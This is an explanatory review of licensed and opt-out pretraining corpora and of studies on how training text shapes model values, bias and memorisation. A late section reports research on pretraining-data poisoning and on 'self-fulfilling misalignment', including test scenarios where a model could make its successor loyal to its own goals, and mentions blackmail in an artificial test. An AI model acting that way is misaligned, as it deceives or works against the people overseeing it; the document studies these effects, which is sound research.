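The Common Pile's developers follow the Open Definition, under which anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. That rules out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. According to *The Common Pile v0.1*, they gathered 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, nearly two thirds of it code. After they filtered out duplicates, poor scans, text in other languages and low-quality code, 1.8 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Olmo 3 7B used about 13 times as many tokens in pretraining.

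Licensed pages are hard to find on the open web. The developers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker, then manually checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text. Only 537 passed. On the others, they could not confirm that the licence covered all the text, since a marker may apply only to a photo on the page. Software also misses licences that appear as an image, and it can't interpret a notice such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". After filtering, the pages from this search made up about 3% of the corpus.

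*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection, also selected by the licence test. It holds 2 trillion tokens, with at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. Old books and newspapers supply 44% of it, and government, legal and financial documents another 20%. Most of the text (57%) is in the public domain. The team mostly relied on libraries to identify works that were out of copyright. Where it couldn't, it applied its own rules based on the author's lifetime and the work's date.

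Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. They note that much open text, such as PDFs of scientific papers, is hardly visible to a general crawler.

### Licences that the owner never gave

*The Common Pile v0.1* describes "licence laundering", in which someone copies a protected work they don't own, posts it elsewhere and labels it as open. The label has no legal force, but a developer who collects text automatically may not notice.

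The Common Pile's developers trusted licence labels less than Langlais and colleagues did. They chose not to use OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence records contain known errors, while Langlais and colleagues used it for most of their science collection. Langlais and colleagues also took transcripts of 2.1 million YouTube videos labelled as open. The Common Pile's developers took 1.1 million videos from 2,000 channels, which they picked by hand because the channels consistently publish their own material. They also discarded wikis that seemed to consist of song lyrics or transcripts, but acknowledge that some mislabelled works probably remain.

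Post-training datasets have the same problem. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, audits them by tracing each one to its original sources and recording the licences by hand. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites this work among its evidence that licence information is often wrong, ambiguous or missing. The Common Pile includes a dataset from the initiative's collection only if the audit found an open licence, the original text came from recognised public-domain sources, and no AI model wrote it. These datasets make up 0.5% of the training mix.

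A licensing mistake can pass from one dataset to the next. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from Stanford. The translation's page lists an open software licence, but Stanford's original forbids commercial use, and its makers ask that models trained on it be used only for research. The Tamil model had already trained on the whole translation.

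A corpus can also carry a valid open licence that doesn't cover the documents inside it. FineWeb's licence lets people reuse the collection, but the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it, so downloading FineWeb under that licence doesn't satisfy the licence test for any article in it.

Developers also differ over share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms. The Common Pile includes text under these licences, but KL3M, another corpus, excludes it and so consists almost entirely of government documents. Applying KL3M's rule to the Common Pile would remove Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and Wikipedia's sister projects, which together supply 22% of its training mix.

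The stricter rule can also exclude much of the training data in smaller projects. For *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the developer wanted to fine-tune a model on 2,657 articles, but only 1,431 had licences that met a standard excluding share-alike. The developer released a model fine-tuned on the 1,431 articles and kept the one fine-tuned on all 2,657 private, because the law is unsettled on whether anyone may release such a model under an open licence.

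AI-generated text raises a further question because the model that wrote it may have learned from unlicensed works. The Common Pile avoids such text altogether. For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues repaired badly scanned books with a tool based on Llama 3, whose training data Meta hasn't disclosed. On very damaged pages, the tool may rewrite the text rather than just correct it, so some of the corpus's public-domain text may contain sentences that its original author didn't write.

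### How models trained on licensed text perform

To compare corpora fairly, the Common Pile's developers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of the same design on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The table gives the average over seven tests and the results on two of them. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best continues a description, often of an everyday activity.

| Corpus | Passes the licence test | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag |
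|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 43.7% | 29.1% | 48.2% |
| OSCAR | No | 40.9% | 27.6% | 40.8% |
| Common Pile | Yes | 40.8% | 29.5% | 39.9% |
| The Pile | No | 39.6% | 27.8% | 35.8% |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 37.6% | 27.0% | 33.6% |
| KL3M | Yes | 36.2% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Models trained on the Common Pile do as well as those trained on FineWeb on academic questions, but much worse on questions about everyday situations. *The Common Pile v0.1* attributes the weaker results to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which few people publish under an open licence. Common Corpus may be better than its score suggests, because all the tests are in English and much of its text is in other languages.

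The developers then trained Comma, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Over eleven tests it averaged 54.7%, slightly ahead of five models of the same size and training length that used unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama (53.4%). But this lead comes from two programming tests, and without them Comma averages 58.9%, about a point behind four of the five.

The amount of permitted text limits these models more than its quality does. For a second version of Comma, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. It averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 (55.8%) and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (58.8%). Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3% on the tests used for the first Comma. A team limited to licensed text could not get close to 36 trillion tokens without extreme repetition. The supply is growing,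 though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and describe them as comparable to others of their size. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B. On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, where Gemma scored about 59% and guessing would score 50%. The model had learned grammar well but did little better than guessing on the reasoning tests, which is also true of several of the small models in the comparison. The team acknowledges that the corpus alone is large enough only for models of limited size.

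A small model trained only on permitted text can also serve as a check on a larger one. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on text from the Common Pile. When a stronger model trained on unlicensed text writes an answer, the software compares the two models' probabilities for each next token and follows the stronger model only as far as a preset limit on the difference allows. This should make it hard to reproduce passages the stronger model has memorised, because TinyComma would rarely predict the same words. TinyComma beats other open models of its size on standard tests but trails the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

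### Applying new refusals to old crawls

The opt-out test leaves far more text to train on. Its largest application described in detail so far is Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English.

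The Apertus team applied later refusals to copies that Common Crawl had already collected:

1. They ranked domains by how much text they supplied to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million from each list.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and looked for rules against AI crawlers.
3. They deleted whatever those rules now barred from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

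Applying websites' AI crawler opt-outs to text collected in earlier years removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If the local newspaper began refusing AI crawlers in 2024, its flood report from 2015 would also be removed.

The filter misses many possible objections. It keeps a site's pages if the robots.txt file is unavailable, so the flood report would stay in if the newspaper had closed and taken down its site. It doesn't check terms of service, and it misses copies of an excluded article on other sites. For code, the team instead kept only permissively licensed files.

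Fan and colleagues applied a similar filter to FineWeb-Edu and measured how much copied text remained. They looked for documents that shared 50 consecutive tokens with a New York Times page. Such documents made up 0.354% of the corpus before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the matches remained. Many were articles that other sites had republished or quoted at length.

### What a model loses without the refused pages

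Fan and colleagues tested whether refusals make a model worse by training two models of identical design, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. One used FineWeb-Edu as published, and the other used a version with 8% fewer tokens that excluded sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. They call the difference between the models' scores the data compliance gap.

To simulate a much wider refusal, the researchers also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model on the rest. The first column of scores averages ten standard tests. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out WinoGrande, a test of what a word in a sentence refers to.

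| Training text | Average | WinoGrande | Average without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
| Without sites that refused | 42.8% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| Without 1,158 news publishers either | 42.6% | 55.2% | 41.4% |

The filtered corpus is ahead overall only because of WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50% and the jump is probably mostly chance. Without that test, it is slightly behind. The gap is tiny either way, but some of the tests were unlikely to show a larger one. For example, on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing.

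Removing the news publishers from the training data didn't make the model worse at answering questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think that other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. The result would probably be different for a small local event such as a flood, which may be reported only in the local newspaper.

The filtered model did worse on factual questions that draw on tables, lists and databases, and on those that present statements altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the missing science and medical sites had supplied many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They didn't test either explanation separately.

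### The medical gap

In a second set of experiments, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on permitted text and continued its training with some of the refused text added back. This takes less compute than training every model from the beginning, and it resembles the situation of a developer who buys licences late in a project. The table shows results after a total of 1.7 trillion training tokens, the last 100 billion of which could include the added text. PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research. In the other test, models judge whether claims about health and science are true.

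| Refused sites added back | Size of the added text | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | about 1 billion tokens | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Medicine | about 10 billion tokens | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | about 1.4 billion tokens | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Medical text is the only addition that clearly helped in its own subject. The evidence for a medical gap comes mainly from the longer run, because in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding medical text raised the score on health and science claims by only 0.6 points and slightly lowered the PubMedQA score. The medical sites also supplied about ten times as much text as the news sites, so a larger collection of news might have had a visible effect too.

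Part of the gap may be avoidable. One of the nine medical sites the team added back is BioMed Central, an open-access publisher whose articles mostly carry an open licence. A developer who respects its robots.txt file can get many of the same articles from PubMed Central, as the Common Pile's developers did. Developers can't replace consumer health sites such as WebMD and Healthline with openly licensed copies, because those sites reserve their copyright.

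### Less memorisation, and somewhat less knowledge

Fan and colleagues also tested how much of 12,800 New York Times articles their models had memorized. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The longest matching stretch was on average 8% shorter for the model trained without refused sites. That model was also slightly less accurate at picking an article's true next words from four options (48.6% against 50.6%).

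It also scored slightly lower on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the events in the articles, with 27.5% compared with 28.9% for the model trained on everything. Guessing would score 25%, so both models did only slightly better than chance. A model of the same size trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text scored 30.2%, so on this test, longer training on other sources more than made up for the missing articles.

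The Apertus team reduced memorisation by changing the training method as well as the text. They used Goldfish loss, which skips a small share of tokens (about 2% for Apertus) when scoring the model's predictions. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines whether each token is skipped, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps and the model is never trained to predict the whole passage word for word.

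To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books into the corpus up to 128 times each. Neither model reproduced them more closely, on average, than passages it had not trained on. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. A different line break is enough to change which words training skips, so a model can learn from one copy the words skipped in another. The same weakness could affect a news article that many sites have republished. Because Apertus combined this method with the opt-out filter, its low memorisation doesn't show what effect the filter had.

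### Whether the result holds for larger models

Fan and colleagues caution that they tested only small models. A larger model memorizes more of its training data, including details that appear in only a few places, so it may lose more when a source is removed. Their longer runs suggest the opposite, since the overall gap on their factual tests shrank with more training, although the gap on the medical tests grew.

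Apertus shows that developers can train a model with 70 billion parameters under the opt-out test, but not how much performance they lose by doing so. The team didn't train a second version that included the sites that had opted out, so readers can only compare Apertus with other developers' models. The table compares the base versions of Apertus and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | General language tests | MMLU |
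|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% |

The smaller Apertus nearly matches its counterpart on both measures, while the larger one is more than ten points behind on academic knowledge. The refused pages, 8% of the English text, are unlikely to explain most of that gap, though they could contribute if large models benefit more from them. Apertus also devotes a much larger share of its training data to other languages, skips some tokens in training, and differs in its sources and design. Training one 8-billion-parameter model with the refused pages and another without them would show their effect much better than any of these comparisons.

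### What permitted corpora contain too much of

The opt-out test changes the subject matter of a corpus only a little. In FineWeb-Edu, Fan and colleagues found that it reduced the shares of news articles and of science and technology, and increased the share of personal blogs, but changed little else. The licence test changes the subject matter a great deal, because people release some kinds of writing under open licences far more often than others. Developers can partly correct the imbalance through weighting. The table, calculated from the figures in *The Common Pile v0.1*, compares the filtered corpus with Comma's main training mix.

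| Kind of text | Share of the filtered corpus | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 36% | 4% |
| Scientific papers | 19% | 34% |
| Program code and discussion of it | 16% | 19% |
| Old books | 7% | 2% |
| Other government and legal text | 7% | 4% |
| Question-and-answer sites and chat | 5% | 14% |
| Wikis | 4% | 10% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Everything else | 2% | 3% |

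Weighting can reduce the share of patents, but it can't add material the corpus lacks. News makes up 0.04% of the training mix, even though training repeats it six times. The largest collection of scientific papers is also uneven, with about 39% on medicine and under 1% on law or philosophy. A model trained on this mix should do relatively well in medicine, the subject most harmed in the opt-out test.

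Books leave copyright only after many decades, so a corpus that depends on the public domain contains a lot of writing from times when open racism and sexism were common in print. Langlais and colleagues warn that training on this text unfiltered would lead models to repeat harmful language. They built a classifier, Celadon, to detect hostility based on race, gender, religion or disability, as well as violent language, and used it to filter the public-domain text. The Common Pile's developers ran a toxicity filter on most of their old books, but not on those from Project Gutenberg or the Biodiversity Heritage Library.

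Such filters are better at catching insults than assumptions. For example, a Victorian novel in which no woman has a profession may contain no hostile sentences. Langlais and colleagues report tests of their models' grammar and everyday reasoning, which don't show whether dated attitudes survived the filtering. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus for social stereotypes and got results similar to those of other fully open models. But Apertus learned mainly from web pages, and they tested it after post-training, so the results reveal little about the effect of old books.

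Langlais and colleagues argue that the old books also offer more varied and creative prose than web pages, without infringing copyright. Many of the documents have dates, so a researcher could train one model on text from before 1900 and another on later text, then compare the attitudes in their answers. The risk from dated attitudes is probably greater for models trained on Common Corpus than for Comma, because old books and newspapers make up 44% of Common Corpus, while old books make up only 2% of Comma's training mix.

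## 2023 to 2026: experiments on how corpora shape values and bias

The most direct way to measure how a corpus affects a model's attitudes is to compare models that differ only in their training text. Because pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, many researchers instead train an existing model on additional text. This shows what effect the text can have, though the effect may be weaker when the text is mixed into trillions of other tokens. Others compare a finished model's answers with its corpus, which shows whether the two match but not why.

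### Early experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of six collections of text. Each collection was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and came from either news sites or Reddit. Both models are small by today's standards, as even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters.

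The team then gave the models the political compass test, which scores responses to 62 statements on subjects such as working mothers and company profits. The social score runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), and the economic score runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

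Next, Feng and colleagues trained five versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect misinformation and hate speech. The table gives each version's scores, including those for detecting hate speech against two groups.

| Added text | Misinformation | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
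| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at spotting hate speech against minorities and stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media than from left-leaning media. The right-leaning versions generally showed the reverse pattern, though the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hate speech against men.

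Because the versions differed only in the added text, the results are good evidence that partisan text can change both a model's answers and its later decisions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, where partisan text is a small part of a large mix. The compass test is also a crude measure, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find its statements vague and its scoring unclear.

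In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, filtering or sources.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested the effect of corpus age by training models on versions of C4 built from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then testing them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Models did worse when the corpus was older or newer than the test material, losing about 0.4 points for each year of difference. Further training on examples from the right year did not remove the loss. The effect almost disappeared in models with only 20 million parameters, so experiments on very small models may miss effects that matter in larger ones.

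A light quality filter, which kept 91% of C4, improved question answering by 2.5% but made the model more likely to produce toxic text. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of C4, reduced toxic output but made question answering 2.7% worse. Removing books from The Pile lowered a combined score for toxic output by about 6%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by about 4%. A court ruling that keeps books out of a corpus could therefore affect how a model writes as well as what it knows.

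These results are stronger evidence about pretraining than those of Feng and colleagues because the models were trained from scratch. But the tests measured accuracy and hostile language, including about gender, race and religion, not the models' political or moral views.

### Political content in open corpora

Later researchers measured the political content of corpora that developers had used to train models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* covers the Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion) model families, which have separate pretraining corpora. The researchers sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and used language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. At least 93% of the documents in each dataset were neutral, and most of those had no political content.

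| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

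The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles that people had labelled, the software found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

To measure the models' views, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They reworded the statements and repeated the questions until they had 2,160 answers for each statement. They used these answers to calculate each model's stance on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, and compared it with the stance of the documents. The average correlation across seven pairings of a model with a dataset was 0.88. The weakest, 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile, was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

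A correlation across eight issues is weak evidence, and the similarity among the pretraining corpora is a bigger obstacle to inferring cause from it. The corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, even more closely than the models correlate with their own corpora. A model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own, so the comparison cannot show that choosing a different corpus would have produced a different model.

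The results suggest that post-training is not the only reason models lean left. Olmo 3's base model already leans the same way as its post-trained versions, though its answers are less consistent. Curation may also affect how strongly a corpus favours some positions. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the pretraining datasets, lean the same way as Dolma 3 on foreign and economic policy, but differ significantly from it in how strongly they lean.

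### State media and the language of the question

Governments can influence a corpus by controlling what people publish in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with two collections of Chinese news. One contained about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

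The researchers found matches for 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the scripted text.

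Waight and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, each on a different kind of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They gave all three versions the same post-training in English. They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and checked whether each version's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the added text made no difference, the new answer should be more favourable about half the time.

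After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

The matched news makes this a strong experiment because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of training on news about Chinese politics. The change also survived post-training, although that training was not designed to correct the model's views on China. The main doubt is that a few thousand articles may have had an unusually large influence because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text.

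The effect is compatible with Bladon and Bent's finding that the base version of the Chinese model Qwen was close to neutral. Waight and colleagues measured a change from an earlier model, and a model can become more favourable to China without strongly favouring it over other countries.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Commercial models could also complete 3 to 10% of the distinctive phrases tested from state-coordinated news, which suggests that they had trained on some of that news.

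The team also tested models on 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is consistent with an effect of state media, but countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the companies that make the models don't disclose their corpora or post-training data.

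State media can make up much more of the available text in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of web training data for Uyghur. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall because they don't face the financial pressure that makes other newspapers charge readers. Open publication therefore gives governments an advantage that open-access campaigners did not intend.

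Some developers try to correct for one-sided coverage in their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the developers of a multilingual European model filtered Russian web pages by topic. Russian law suppresses criticism of official positions on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian pages about them tend to express a single view. Removing these pages still leaves the corpus without the opposing articles that people were afraid to publish.

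Comparisons of finished models can't easily separate the effects of training text from those of company policy. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models rate political figures differently depending on the language of the question and the region where the developer is based. The region affects the training text, the languages the company supports, and how it moderates answers, so a Chinese model's answers in Chinese could reflect any of the three.

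### How writing about AI gets into a corpus

Corpora also contain a lot of writing about AI. Researchers who worry that AI systems will deceive people or resist being shut down publish much of their work on open sites such as arXiv and the AI Alignment Forum. Novelists and screenwriters have told stories about such systems for much longer, and openly readable reviews and encyclopaedia articles summarise the plots.

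The five decisions that determine how much a model trains on a text all favour writing about misbehaving AI. The pages are free to read, and many site owners allow crawlers. Links between forums, blogs and papers help a crawler find them. Many quality filters favour long explanatory essays. Developers may then repeat some of the sources, as Olmo 3's did when they used arXiv papers 2.4 times on average. All of this can happen without anyone intending to train a model on writing about misbehaving AI.

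Forums and comment sections also let people add text to websites they don't own, and sincere discussions about AI enter pretraining corpora this way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker could use the same route to plant harmful text. The paper also introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of the planted text would remain after crawling and filtering.

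Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a list of search terms to measure how much AI-related text is in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The terms covered general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, including fictional ones such as HAL 9000, and the search flagged 9.3% of the text. The share that describes how AI systems behave is probably much smaller, because a page can match a term while being mainly about something else.

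### Changing how AI appears in the corpus

Tice and colleagues then tested whether this writing affects a model's behaviour. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about untrustworthy AI might behave like the AI in those stories when told that it is an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system pursues aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for it.

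They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or higher-quality text. One model used the ordinary corpus. For another, the team removed the flagged text and repeated other pages to replace it. The remaining two used the ordinary corpus with about 1% of extra text that language models had written for the experiment. One model's added documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions, while the other's described AI systems choosing good ones in similar situations. The documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

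The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The added documents covered the situations in the article-based questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question, but not those in the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

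| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Flagged text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers to particular situations. But a single AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the effect might be smaller in a very different test.

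The evidence that negative stories cause misbehaviour is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the model that moved from 45% to 51% went from slightly preferring the good action to having almost no preference. The added stories made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered corpus provides better evidence, because removing ordinary web text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter removed whole documents, including any useful text on other subjects.

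All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model whose corpus included text about well-behaved AI. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing a pretraining corpus can affect a model's values after post-training.

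Including the negative stories throughout pretraining made the model more misaligned at first, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. Other versions of the experiment added the stories only near the end of pretraining, and these produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

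The timing of the good examples also mattered. Adding them throughout pretraining led to 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 15.2% when they were added only in a short final stage. The short version used about 500 million tokens of new documents, a tenth of what the full version used. A developer who dislikes how the web portrays AI can therefore change that portrayal's effect on a model with fairly little new text, without persuading anyone to write differently or removing all the existing text. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

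The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The test is also much simpler than real work, in which a model might have to act over many steps without being offered two labelled choices. The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed the gap. The good examples also didn't prevent the effect that Betley and colleagues found, in which a model trained on insecure code begins to misbehave on other subjects.

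### The case that post-training sets values

Many researchers think the values users see come mostly from post-training. Bladon and Bent's results, described earlier, support this view, because nearly all the base models they tested were close to neutral between countries and clear preferences appeared only after pretraining.

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the change as it happened by asking four models 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. The base models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, Stanford's set of instructions and answers.

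For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but made answers supporting immigration 15 points more likely. The models' answers largely shifted toward the stance of their training examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach a view on immigration.

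The next step, in which a model learns from preferred and rejected answers, had little effect on values. In the usual datasets, the two answers differ more in style or length than in their position on an issue. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that took opposite sides, one training method raised the likelihood of support for immigration by 53 points. So this step can change a model's values if the paired answers express different ones.

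Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for Gemini, a much larger commercial model. It found that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team limits this conclusion to Gemini and says it may not hold for future versions.

Post-training can also change values that nobody meant to change. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values became stronger in Olmo 3 during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during training on preferred answers. They could predict many of the changes from the preference data before training on it. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models 15 values separately. Teaching one value changed others, and teaching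 any of the 15 made the models more flattering and more inclined to talk as if they were human.

These studies show that a small amount of post-training can quickly change what a model says about a disputed subject, but they don't show that the corpus is unimportant. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so it could not have detected an effect of different corpora. Google attributes its result to pretraining and fine-tuning together, without saying how much each contributes.

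A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing fine-tuning examples of an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. The traits include negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in an artificial test. The post considers seven explanations. The visible examples are probably not the only cause, since deleting them would then have worked much better.

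Pretraining can also influence the reward models used in some post-training methods. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Those based on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those based on Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as care and friendship. The two companies' pretrained models already differed in the same way. This difference may come from their corpora, but the companies have not released these, and the models also differ in design.

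*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models for five kinds of moral concern. Even before post-training, this activity distinguished text that raised each concern in all seven models. Post-training strengthened or weakened the pattern but didn't create it. This shows that pretraining teaches models to recognise moral subjects, but it doesn't show which side they will take. The earlier study of stereotypes, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found similar continuity for gender, profession and race.

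The two views are easier to reconcile if post-training mainly changes the behaviour its examples cover. Bhatia and colleagues found large changes on immigration after training with examples that took a position on it. Effects of the corpus persisted in the two experiments where post-training did little to oppose them. Waight and colleagues used general post-training in English and then asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, while Tice and colleagues used safety examples that barely covered the scenarios they tested. If this explanation is right, corpora matter most for subjects and languages that developers neglect in post-training. Training Tice's four models on many examples about deception and shutdown would be a good test, because the gap between the models should then shrink.

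### Opt-outs and a model's values

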